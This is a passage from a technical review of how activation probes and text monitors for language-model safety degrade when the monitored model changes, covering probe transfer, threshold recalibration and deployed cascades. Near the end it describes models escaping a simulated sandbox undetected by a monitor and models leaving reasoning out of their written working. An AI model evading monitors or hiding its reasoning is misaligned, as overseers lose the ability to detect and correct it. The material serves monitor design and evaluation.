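| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
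| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The change in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a second dataset not used in training, it ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. Small losses remain possible, since the 95% interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B extends to a loss of 0.045. Tsatsos warns that the intervals are too narrow because the eight rounds of testing share most of their training data. A probe trained on the successor itself did better than the reused one in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033.

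A classifier that reads only the text of the prompt is an alternative to keeping the old probe, and it doesn't become outdated when the model changes. The best one that Tsatsos tried had an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below every probe. On OR-Bench it had 0.640, while the probes on the base models ranged from 0.669 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.840 for Qwen2.5-32B. An operator of the Llama model would therefore lose very little on OR-Bench by using the text classifier.

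### Why a rotation of 35 degrees costs so little

The last column of the table gives each successor's rotation, which is the angle between its safety direction and the base model's. Tsatsos defines a model's *safety direction* as its average activation on unsafe prompts minus its average on safe ones. Distillation rotated other directions by similar amounts, including 38 that Tsatsos built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How".

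A probe's score changes only when activations move along its weight vector, as in Shire and Kim's measurements. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so movement in any of the 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to that vector leaves the score unchanged.

A simple model can estimate how much performance a linear probe loses when its weights are rotated. In this model, the safe and unsafe prompts form two round Gaussian clouds, each with standard deviation σ in every direction, and their centres are *d*σ apart. The best linear probe has its weights along the line between the centres, and its mean scores for the two classes are *d* standard deviations apart. The rotation turns the weights away from that line by an angle θ.

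1. Projecting the centres onto the new direction shrinks the distance between them to *d*σ cos θ.
2. The spread of the scores is still σ, because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction.
3. The probe therefore keeps a share cos θ of the separation.
4. The difference between a random unsafe score and a random safe one is Gaussian, with mean *d*σ cos θ and standard deviation σ√2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

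AUROC = Φ(*d* cos θ / √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For the distilled Llama model, the successor's own probe has an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to *d* = 2.09. A rotation of 35.1° should reduce *d* to 82% of that, or 1.71, which gives an AUROC of 0.886. The transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.897. Even the predicted drop is only about 0.04, because the cosine falls slowly at first. A rotation of 17° removes 4% of the separation, 35° removes 18%, and 60° removes half.

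The transferred probes kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95% of the separation on the four distilled models, where the formula predicts 82% to 86%. The excess could be because real clouds aren't round. Suppose the classes stay 2 apart along the probe's weights, with a standard deviation of 1, and training also pushes them 1.15 apart in a perpendicular direction where the standard deviation is 3. The line between the centres turns by 30°, but the frozen probe's scores don't change. A new probe that used both directions would reach a separation of √(2² + (1.15/3)²) = 2.04, so the old one keeps 98% of that.

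The excess is only suggestive, because each of the four shares has a margin of error of 11 to 19 percentage points, and on the chat models the share was above the prediction in two cases and below it in two. It seems safe to conclude, though, that the angle is a poor guide to whether a probe still works. The two largest rotations, both about 35°, came with changes in AUROC of −0.003 and −0.011, and among the chat models a rotation of 34° came with a change of −0.006.

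### The same ranking with a different error rate

Tsatsos also set a threshold at which the base-model probes caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. On OR-Bench, the same threshold caught 19%, 22%, 22% and 34% of the toxic prompts. Even in the best case, an operator who expected to miss one harmful request in ten would have missed about two in three. The monitored model was the same in both tests, but the probes gave OR-Bench's toxic prompts lower scores.

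Replacing the model shifted the error rates as well. At the default threshold, an estimated 50% probability of harm, the base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them, even though AUROC on OR-Bench changed by no more than 0.042. Shire and Kim also found that error rates shifted while AUROC changed little across successive public releases of a model. Tsatsos recommends recalibrating on each new dataset, and the distilled-model results are a good reason to recalibrate for each new model too.

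### From base models to chat models

In an earlier study, *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) found that probes can still work after instruction tuning. They trained probes on base models to predict the model's answers to questions that chat models refuse, such as the average IQ of a country. They then applied the probes to the chat versions and compared the predictions with answers obtained through *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a refusal. On many questions, the transferred probes did about as well as probes trained on the chat model. They did much worse on others, especially about political figures and invented names, though in many of those cases the chat model's own probe was also poor. Transfer from chat to base models was also far from complete for a probe that reads responses. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind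 Spot* (2026), probes trained on chat models had an AUROC of 0.717 on the base version of Mistral and 0.700 on that of Llama.

Other evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which can also rebuild an activation from its separate features. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used autoencoders trained on base models to reconstruct the activations of chat models. On Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the reconstructions preserved the chat model's ability to predict text almost as well as those of an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself. Transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much between the base and chat versions. It also failed on extremely large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at line breaks and the beginning-of-text marker. For Mistral-7B, training the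 autoencoder on 5 million more tokens fixed the problem with large activations, compared with 800 million tokens to train one from scratch.

Galichin and colleagues repeated this with six pairs of models from three families. Autoencoders trained on base models left 7 to 8 percentage points more of the variance unexplained when applied to chat models processing conversations. About 5 of those points came from changing the text from pre-training data to conversations, and only 2 to 3 came from changing the model.

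But the chat models often used different features. On the 13% to 17% of tokens where the base and chat activations diverged substantially, Galichin and colleagues found that the features active in both models made up only 10% to 50% of the features active in either. They also listed the 64 features in each version of Gemma-2-2B that respond most specifically to harmful instructions, and only 5 appeared on both lists.

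This limits what the autoencoder results imply for monitors. An autoencoder with 65,536 features can describe an unfamiliar activation by combining different features. A frozen probe has a single set of weights, so its scores can change if harmful prompts start to activate other features, even when the autoencoder reconstructs the activations well.

### Moving a probe to an unrelated model

Models that share a base model start from the same coordinates. Models trained separately don't, and Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove how different the coordinates can be even when the models behave identically. If two models give the same output scores for every input then, under some technical conditions, an invertible matrix A and a constant vector *c* connect their final-layer activations:

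*h′* = A*h* + *c*

An old probe with weights *w* computes *w* · *h*. To get the same score from the new activations, a probe has to compute *w* · A⁻¹(*h′* − *c*), which is still linear but has different weights and a different constant. The old weights may therefore give meaningless scores on the second model, even though it holds all the information that the first one does.

The theorem covers only the final layer and models with matching outputs, though Lee and Kondor also prove a version for outputs that nearly match. It helps explain why a fitted linear map can make an outdated probe work again, as in Duan's realignment. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted such maps between language models of different sizes and used them to transfer autoencoder weights. They found that small and large models represent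 features in very similar ways. However, each pair of models needs its own map.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, by Tim Bakker and Christos Louizos of Qualcomm, describes an *anchored probe* that doesn't require fitting a map.

1. Choose a few hundred prompts as *anchors*. They need no labels.
2. Run the anchors through the monitored model and store their activations.
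3. For each new case with activation *u*, compute the angle between *u* and each anchor's activation *v*, which is arccos(*u* · *v* / ‖*u*‖‖*v*‖).
4. Give the probe this list of angles instead of the activation.

With 300 anchors, the list has 300 entries, whatever the size of the model. To move the probe to another model, an operator repeats step 2 on that model without changing the probe's weights. In the main version, *u* and *v* are the activations of all layers joined into one vector, so the operator doesn't have to match layers between models.

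A toy case with three anchor prompts, one harmless, one borderline and one harmful, shows why this can work. Model A represents each prompt with two numbers, and model B uses three. The anchors' activations, in that order, are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) in model A, and (0, 0, 2), (0, 3, 3) and (0, 1, 0) in model B. Of two new prompts, the first has activation (1, 1.73) in model A and (1, 4, 2) in model B, and the second has (1.73, 1) and (1, 2, 4). A probe trained on model A has learned to weight the angles to the three anchors by 1, 0 and −1, so its score is the angle to the harmless anchor minus the angle to the harmful one.

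| Prompt and model | Angle to harmless anchor | Angle to borderline anchor | Angle to harmful anchor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt, model A | 60° | 15° | 30° | +30 |
| First prompt, model B | 64° | 22° | 29° | +35 |
| Second prompt, model A | 30° | 15° | 60° | −30 |
| Second prompt, model B | 29° | 22° | 64° | −35 |

An ordinary probe with two weights couldn't take model B's activations as input. The anchored probe flags the first prompt and passes the second on both models, but it depends on the two models arranging prompts similarly around the anchors. If the first prompt had been near the harmless anchor in model B, its score would have been wrong, even if a new probe could easily have told the two prompts apart.

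### How well anchored probes transfer

For their safety test, Bakker and Louizos had six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters respond to prompts from two public datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. Meta's text monitor Llama-Guard-3-8B labelled the responses safe or unsafe, and the probes learned to predict its labels. Other probes predicted which answer to a quiz question was true, or whether a half-written solution to a maths problem would be correct. Before each transfer, Bakker and Louizos picked the probe that had done best on the other models for which they had labels. The figures below are AUROCs.

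| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe responses, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Correct maths solutions, MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| True answers, MMLU (two choices) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| True answers, TruthfulQA (two choices) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |

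These are good results for a method that uses no labels from the new model. As a check, Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same number of dimensions. Those probes performed at chance.

The losses are larger at a low false positive rate. On MATH-500, where the probe's "positive" cases are correct solutions, recall at a 10% false positive rate fell from 49% to 39%. In a variant of the BeaverTails test, AUROC fell from 0.941 to 0.840, while recall at the same false positive rate fell from 82% to about 60%. These figures assume a threshold that gives exactly 10% false positives on the new model, which an operator would first have to find.

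Some transfers failed. On OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred maths probe had an AUROC of 0.524, which is near chance, while an anchored probe trained on GPT-OSS had 0.787. On TruthfulQA, every probe from another model was near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, the least accurate of the six models on those questions, although the model's own probe worked well. Transfer between model sizes also depended on direction. A probe moved from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one had an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.960 for the larger model's own probe, but transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was near chance.

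The safety probes also did worse on newer models from outside the original six. On Toxic-chat they had an AUROC of 0.876 on OLMo-3-7B, 0.726 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.669 on GPT-OSS-20B. The BeaverTails figures for Gemma and GPT-OSS were lower still, at 0.630 and 0.575, but those two models gave so few unsafe responses (about 10 and 3 in a test set of 200) that the figures are unreliable. Any safety monitor is harder to check on a new model when that model rarely gives unsafe responses.

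Anchoring can also keep a probe working after a developer fine-tunes the model it was trained on. Bakker and Louizos repeated their XSTest experiment with refusal training, this time joining activations from six layers before computing the angles and reusing the anchor activations from before the update. They tested LoRA and QLoRA adapters trained on 256 or 512 examples.

| Loss of AUROC after refusal training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
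|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, one layer | 0.048 to 0.081 | 0.080 to 0.098 |
| Anchored probe, one layer | 0.065 to 0.130 | 0.040 to 0.074 |
| Anchored probe, six layers joined | 0.001 to 0.012 | 0.033 to 0.042 |

The second row suggests that anchoring isn't what protects the probe on the 7B model, because single-layer anchored probes did worse there than ordinary ones in all four settings. Joining the layers may account for much of the benefit, but the update experiment didn't include an ordinary probe on the same six joined layers, which would have settled this. Running the anchors through the updated model again gave mixed results. With 512 examples, it made the six-layer probe worse on both models, and on Qwen2.5-3B the loss after LoRA grew from 0.036 to 0.065.

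### Why the studies disagree

Distillation on 800,000 examples barely degraded the probes, while training adapters on a few hundred examples degraded them noticeably. The three studies differ in several ways besides how the model was updated.

| | Tsatsos | Duan | Bakker and Louizos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | XSTest | XSTest and three others | XSTest |
| Updates | Distillation, instruction tuning | Quantisation, adapters for three purposes | Quantisation, refusal adapters |
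| Layer | The best on the training data | Six fixed layers | The same six |
| Tokens | Average of the last eight | Final token | Final token |
| Test prompts | Groups absent from training | Held-out 30% | Held-out 30% |
| Change in AUROC on XSTest after training | −0.011 to +0.027 | Medians of −0.001 to −0.010 | −0.048 to −0.098 |

Differences in task explain most of the conflict between Tsatsos's and Duan's results. The large losses in Duan's benchmark came mainly from probes for privacy and harmfulness, while the XSTest monitor, the most stable of the four, lost about as little as Tsatsos's probes did. Tsatsos's result is therefore weak evidence that a privacy probe would survive distillation. Differences in task can't explain why Bakker and Louizos saw large losses on XSTest itself.

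The choice of layer can't explain much of why the losses were small, either. Tsatsos chose the layer that worked best on the training prompts, which might favour stable layers, but a simpler probe tested at every layer of all eight successors lost at most 0.030.

Token position and prompt format are more plausible causes. Duan put each prompt in the chat format and read the activations at its final token, just before the model's response. Galichin and colleagues measured refusal at that same position, and training a model to refuse may well change the activations there more than elsewhere. Tsatsos averaged over eight tokens and gave the models raw text. Raw text made the comparison with the base models fair, but deployed successors normally receive prompts in the chat format. Position and format can't be the whole explanation either, because Duan's XSTest probes held up under the same conditions.

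The remaining possible explanations are the training data and the test prompts. Brief, narrow training may disturb a safety probe more than long, varied training does. Half of the training examples for Bakker and Louizos's adapters taught the model to answer an unsafe prompt with one of five stock refusals, and training lasted only 32 or 64 steps. Shire and Kim likewise found more damage after 25 steps of safety training than after 400. The test prompts also differed. Duan's XSTest probes started from a median AUROC of 0.993 and Tsatsos's from about 0.9, because Tsatsos's were tested on unfamiliar groups of prompts. A probe that can't rely on familiar phrasing may lose less accuracy when an update changes how the model represents that phrasing. Both explanations are conjectures, because the three studies differ in too many ways to separate the causes.

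Studies also disagree about how much reinforcement learning affects probes. Tsatsos tested checkpoints trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone, but set them aside because their activations had barely changed and AUROC had changed by at most 0.002. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tracked a probe while a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model was trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The probe identified which of several words a prompt had paired with a given name, a task unrelated to safety. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and refitting raised it only to 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered about half of the loss, compared with 98% in Duan's benchmark, so in this case the updated model's activations had become harder for any linear probe to read.

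## Deployed monitors and the setting of their thresholds

Google DeepMind has put activation probes into the public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by János Kramár and colleagues at the company, describes the experiments that informed them. The probes flag prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash that ask for help with cyberattacks. Such prompts are hard to pick out because they closely resemble security professionals' questions and, to a lesser extent, ordinary coding questions.

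### Choosing the threshold

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on a *validation set*, a collection of labelled prompts that played no part in training. They gave each kind of error a weight *w* and picked the threshold with the lowest weighted average:

weighted error = Σ *wᵢ* · error rateᵢ / Σ *wᵢ*

The researchers gave a weight of 50 to flagging an ordinary harmless prompt, 5 to missing an attack, and 2 to flagging a hard negative (here a harmless question about security). They set the threshold on a validation set that contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the weight of 2 affected only their comparison of finished probes. The other two weights meant that they would accept up to ten more percentage points of missed attacks to avoid one more point of false alarms on ordinary prompts.

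In the earlier worked example, harmless scores follow N(0,1) and harmful ones N(3,1). With these weights, the best threshold is the score at which the harmful curve is ten times as high as the harmless one. The ratio of the two curves at score *s* is exp(3*s* − 4.5), which equals 10 at *s* = 2.27. At that threshold, the false positive rate is 1.2% and the recall is 77%.

The choice of weights strongly affects both error rates. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but changed it because the probes missed too many. In the worked example, a weight of 1 would put the threshold at 2.80, with 0.25% false positives and 58% recall. The real probes showed the same tradeoff. With the new weight, the design they eventually selected missed 9% of short attacks instead of 17%, but false alarms on ordinary prompts rose from 0.2% to 0.7%.

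Choosing the weights also involves an unstated assumption about how common attacks are. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, there are 999 other prompts that could raise a false alarm for every attack that could be missed. Weighting the false positive rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate then means treating one missed attack as about 100 times as bad as one false alarm. If attacks became ten times rarer, keeping the same weights would mean treating a missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad. A threshold can therefore become outdated even when neither the monitored model nor the probe has changed.

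Kramár and colleagues deliberately tested the probes on data unlike the validation set. None of the ordinary prompts in the validation set involved coding, while all of those in the test set did. The test set also included long conversations, jailbreaks and prompts of around 900,000 tokens. Testing on different data is a better guide to performance in use than the usual random split of one dataset, since an operator can't choose what users will send.

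### Longer prompts, same model

Long prompts degraded the monitors' performance the most. For each monitor in the table below, the weights, the threshold and the monitored model are the same for short and long prompts.

| Monitor | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
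| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Probe on the highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given instructions | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, given instructions | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% |

The linear probe fails because it averages over the whole prompt. A 500-token request makes up less than 0.1% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely changes the score. An operator who tracked only the false alarm rate would not have noticed the failure, because that rate halved.

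A probe that looks for the highest-scoring tokens tends to raise false alarms on long prompts. Each extra token is another chance of a high score, so even a harmless prompt will usually contain one if it has hundreds of thousands of tokens. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. An attention probe trained on long prompts did about as well, but cost 22 times as much to train.

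The two language models in the table read text instead of activations, but one of them missed more than half of the long attacks. Reading text therefore does not protect a monitor against a change in the inputs. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation and 42% of attacks that a language model had reworded.

### Cascades

Using a language model to monitor all traffic is expensive. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reports that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. A *cascade* reduces this cost by having a cheap monitor handle the easy cases.

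The Gemini cascade has two thresholds, *t*₀ and *t*₁. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is below *t*₀ and flags it if the score is above *t*₁. If the score is between the two, a language model decides. Kramár and colleagues found the best pair of thresholds.

1. Sort the validation prompts by the probe's score, and begin with the language model judging all of them.
2. Calculate how the weighted error would change if the probe passed the lowest-scoring prompts itself, or flagged the highest-scoring ones itself.
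3. Transfer prompts to the probe from whichever end adds less error for each call to the language model that it saves.
4. Continue until the probe judges everything, recording the cost and the error along the way.

Sending only some prompts to the language model can reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. A cascade of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide enough that the two may be equally accurate. The cascade clearly costs less, but the exact saving is uncertain. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* gives the share of prompts sent to the language model as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, and a fiftieth of the cost fits the lower figure better.

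Cunningham and colleagues studied a simpler cascade for requests about biological weapons, with a single threshold. The second monitor sees everything above it, and everything below it passes. The cost is

total cost = cost of first stage + *f* × cost of second stage

where *f* is the share of harmless prompts that go on to the second stage. Harmful prompts are too rare to matter to the bill. They compared several first stages that reuse the monitored model's own computation. One was a linear probe that keeps a running average of the token scores and takes its highest value. Another was a copy of the model's last layer, retrained as a classifier. On its own, the probe did about as well as a separate classifier costing 2% as much to run as the monitored model, and the retrained layer slightly better than one costing 25%. As first stages, both cut the cost of the full classifier more than tenfold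 with little loss of accuracy.

These savings depend on the first threshold staying calibrated. Suppose the first stage costs 0.1% as much as the second, and its scores follow the curves of the worked example. A threshold of 1.645 sends 5% of harmless prompts onward, for a total cost of 5.1% of running the second stage on everything. It also stops 9% of harmful prompts from reaching the second stage. If an update raises every score by 0.5, *f* rises to 12.6% and the total cost more than doubles, which an operator will probably notice. If the update instead lowers every score by 0.5, the total cost falls by two thirds, which an operator could easily mistake for a gain in efficiency, but the share of harmful prompts that never reach the second stage rises from 9% to 20%.

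Longer prompts could also raise costs by triggering more false alarms, even if the monitored model is not updated. In the Gemini tests, a linear probe with the same kind of running average flagged 1% of short harmless prompts and 14% of long ones.

Anthropic has since built a cascade for production use, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes. Light classifiers screen all traffic and send suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more computation, and linear probes work alongside classifiers that read the text. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that the first stage escalates doubtful requests that the previous system might have refused. A false alarm at that stage therefore uses some extra computation instead of annoying a user, so the operator can set a lower first threshold.

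### Resetting the threshold on harmless traffic

When a threshold no longer gives the intended error rates, an operator can recalibrate in several ways, which need different labels. The least demanding is to match a quantile. Run *n* harmless cases through the updated system and set

new threshold = the score that a share α of the harmless cases exceed

where α is the intended false positive rate. Shire and Kim's reset with stored harmless prompts was of this kind. It needs no harmful examples.

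Two updates to the worked example show when it works. The first raises every score by 0.5. The second raises harmless scores by 0.5 and lowers harmful ones by 0.5, which narrows the distance between the two curves from 3 to 2.

| | Threshold | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 2.326 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Uniform shift, old threshold | 2.326 | 3.4% | 88% |
| Uniform shift, reset threshold | 2.826 | 1.0% | 75% |
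| Narrowing, old threshold | 2.326 | 3.4% | 57% |
| Narrowing, reset threshold | 2.826 | 1.0% | 37% |

Resetting the threshold after the uniform shift restores both the false positive rate and recall. After the narrowing, it restores the false positive rate but lowers recall from 57% to 37%, and getting recall back to 75% would require a false positive rate of 9.2%. An operator who has only the harmless scores can't tell which change has happened, because those scores are the same in both cases.

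Resetting the threshold is also imprecise when the target false positive rate is low. With 1,000 harmless cases and a target of 1%, only ten scores lie above the threshold, and the true rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 10,000 cases, it will usually be between 0.8% and 1.2%.

An operator can set the threshold from unlabeled live traffic, provided that harmful cases are rare. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, flagging the highest-scoring 1% of all traffic gives a false positive rate of 0.93%, which is close enough to the 1% target. If one in 100 is harmful, the harmful cases take up much of the flagged 1%, so the threshold ends up too high and recall falls from 75% to 63%. The method is therefore least suitable during a surge of misuse, when harmful cases are more common.

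The harmless cases used to set a threshold also have to resemble current traffic. With one of the Gemini probes, a threshold that gave 1% false positives on short prompts gave 82% on long ones. It would make sense for a service that receives both to keep separate thresholds for different prompt lengths.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt, turns raw scores into probabilities with a logistic curve:

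*p* = σ(*As* + *B*)

The operator fits the two numbers *A* and *B* to labelled cases by minimising

−Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

where *y* is 1 for harmful cases and 0 for harmless ones. This needs labels of both kinds, with scores from the updated system. As with revalidation, the old test set will do for a probe that reads prompts, but not for a monitor that reads responses. Two numbers take far fewer labels to fit than the thousands of weights in a probe.

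On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, the worked example starts with *A* = 3 and *B* = −4.5. The uniform shift changes *B* to −6 and leaves *A* at 3. The narrowing gives *A* = 2 and *B* = −3. The fall in *A* shows that the two classes now overlap more, which an operator couldn't detect from the harmless scores alone. The operator should then consider refitting the probe, because Platt scaling with a positive *A* keeps the cases in the same order and so can't restore the lost recall.

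### Correcting for a changed base rate

An operator can adjust probabilities fitted on a balanced test set to suit traffic in which harm is rare. If π is the base rate in the data used for fitting and π′ the current one, the correction is

new log-odds = old log-odds − log(π / (1 − π)) + log(π′ / (1 − π′))

This method needs no labels for individual cases, but it needs π′ and assumes a pure prior probability shift. A change in the base rate also moves the best threshold if the operator wants to keep the same trade-off between one missed attack and one false alarm. Doubling the base rate from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000 would lower the threshold from 2.27, the value the Gemini weights produced, to 2.04.

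The difficulty is finding π′. If a monitor with recall *R* and false positive rate *F* flags a share *q* of all traffic, then

π′ = (*q* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*)

With the original curves, *q* is 1.07% and the formula gives the correct base rate of one in 1,000. If the uniform shift goes unnoticed, the monitor flags 3.5% of traffic, and an operator who still assumes *F* = 1% and *R* = 75% will estimate a base rate of 3.3%, 33 times too high. Even an error of a tenth of a percentage point in *F* changes the estimate by more than the true base rate. For rare harms, labelling a random sample of traffic is much safer, although a sample of 10,000 cases would contain only about ten harmful ones.

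### Adjusting the threshold continuously

The methods so far assume that someone decides to recalibrate. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which the statisticians Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021 for prediction intervals, makes a small correction after every case. A version for false alarms keeps a working rate αₜ and sets the threshold at the score that a share αₜ of stored harmless cases exceed. After each new harmless case it updates

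αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the monitor wrongly flagged the case and 0 if it passed it, and γ is the step size. A false alarm raises the threshold, and each correct pass lowers it slightly. After *T* harmless cases, the overall false positive rate differs from the target α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ*T*)

This holds for any sequence of scores, as long as the monitor flags nothing when αₜ is zero or less and everything when αₜ is one or more. With a 1% target and γ = 0.005, the bound is 0.2 percentage points after 100,000 harmless cases.

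But that step size is too large for a safety monitor. Each false alarm lowers αₜ by almost 0.005, so three close together would take it from 0.01 to below zero, and the monitor would then flag nothing for roughly the next 100 harmless cases. A step of 0.0005 makes such gaps unlikely. The monitor would still adapt to the uniform shift within about 2,000 harmless cases, but the guarantee would take ten times as long to become useful.

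The method needs labels quickly. If harm is rare, an operator can count every unflagged case as harmless and have reviewers label only the flagged ones, which they label anyway. This controls only false alarms. After the narrowing, the method would settle at the same 1% false positive rate and 37% recall as a one-off threshold reset.

### What laboratories disclose about upkeep

Refitting the Gemini probes should take fairly little effort, since the old labels would still apply. Kramár and colleagues trained them on only 3,175 prompts. They saved the activations to disk, trained each design 100 times from different random starting points, and kept the version that did best on the validation set.

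Google has not said publicly whether it refits its probes for each new version of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* gives no schedule for refitting and no error rates for the same probe on two versions of Gemini. Google has since moved on to Gemini 4, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) evaluates how well the misuse safeguards cover dangerous requests and resist jailbreaks. But testing a whole set of safeguards together may not show that one probe has lost recall, because another safeguard can catch what the probe misses.

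Google DeepMind (2026) describes AI monitors that review an agent's reasoning, plans and actions. The company constantly measures the monitors' coverage of traffic, recall and response time. These measures are sensible, but they don't include the false positive rate, and recall can be measured only on misbehaviour that someone has staged or already found.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also published some figures for the monitors on their internal AI systems. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how often those cases pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every case that employees had flagged on their own, but this is reassuring about subtle misbehaviour only if employees notice it. None of the three companies appears to have published a rule for when to refit a monitor, or the error rates of the same monitor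 before and after the monitored model changed.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has disclosed more about its monitor for detecting cheating in its evaluations. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, and used examples of cheating that people had identified to estimate how much the monitor missed. It treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. Any operator could repeat this modest procedure for each new model.

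### Text monitors and newer models

AISI also has some of the only measurements of how monitors perform against successive generations of models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the results for a wider audience.

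In one experiment, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts. The rate was less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for an unidentified newer model. The Mythos figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and it comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off.

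It would be wrong to read this as a threefold loss of recall. The 45% combines two things:

share escaping unnoticed = share escaping × share of escapes that the monitor misses

If earlier models escaped in 30% of attempts and the monitor missed half of those escapes, 15% of attempts would end in an undetected escape. With the same monitor, a model that escaped in 90% of attempts would raise that figure to 45%. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The rise in undetected escapes does show that the risk has grown for anyone relying on such a monitor, but a developer would want to know the escape rate and the monitor's miss rate separately before deciding whether to improve the sandbox or the monitor.

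Monitors that read a model's written reasoning face a different difficulty, because newer models can leave more out of it. 凤凰网 reports that, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reported that their newest models are harder to monitor than earlier ones.

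Neither recalibrating a monitor nor refitting it on the same text can help if the text no longer contains the evidence. In Duan's benchmark, refitting worked because the updated models' activations still contained the information that the probes needed. Activations might also reveal reasoning that a model doesn't write down, but the AISI experiments with text monitors don't test this.

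## Card fraud detection, where labels arrive late and only for some cases

Researchers working with payment companies have given more detail about how they maintain fraud monitors than AI developers have about maintaining their own monitors. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes the daily routine of a system modelled on one in real use.

1. The payment terminal checks the PIN and the balance, and simple rules block payments that are obviously fraudulent.
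2. The company authorises the remaining payments. A classifier scores each one, using its details and the cardholder's past spending.
3. Investigators phone the cardholders with the highest-scoring payments and record whether each payment was fraudulent. If it was, they block the card and check its other recent payments, so one alert can produce several labels.
4. Customers report some of the frauds that the investigators missed. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, the company records it as genuine.
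5. At the end of the day, the company retrains the classifier on the labels it has.

### How late the labels are

Fraud labels can take days or months to arrive. Nguyen, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the time between the first fraud on a card and the moment the company blocked it. The company blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. Formal disputes take longer. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the wait for a fraud label at 30 to 180 days.

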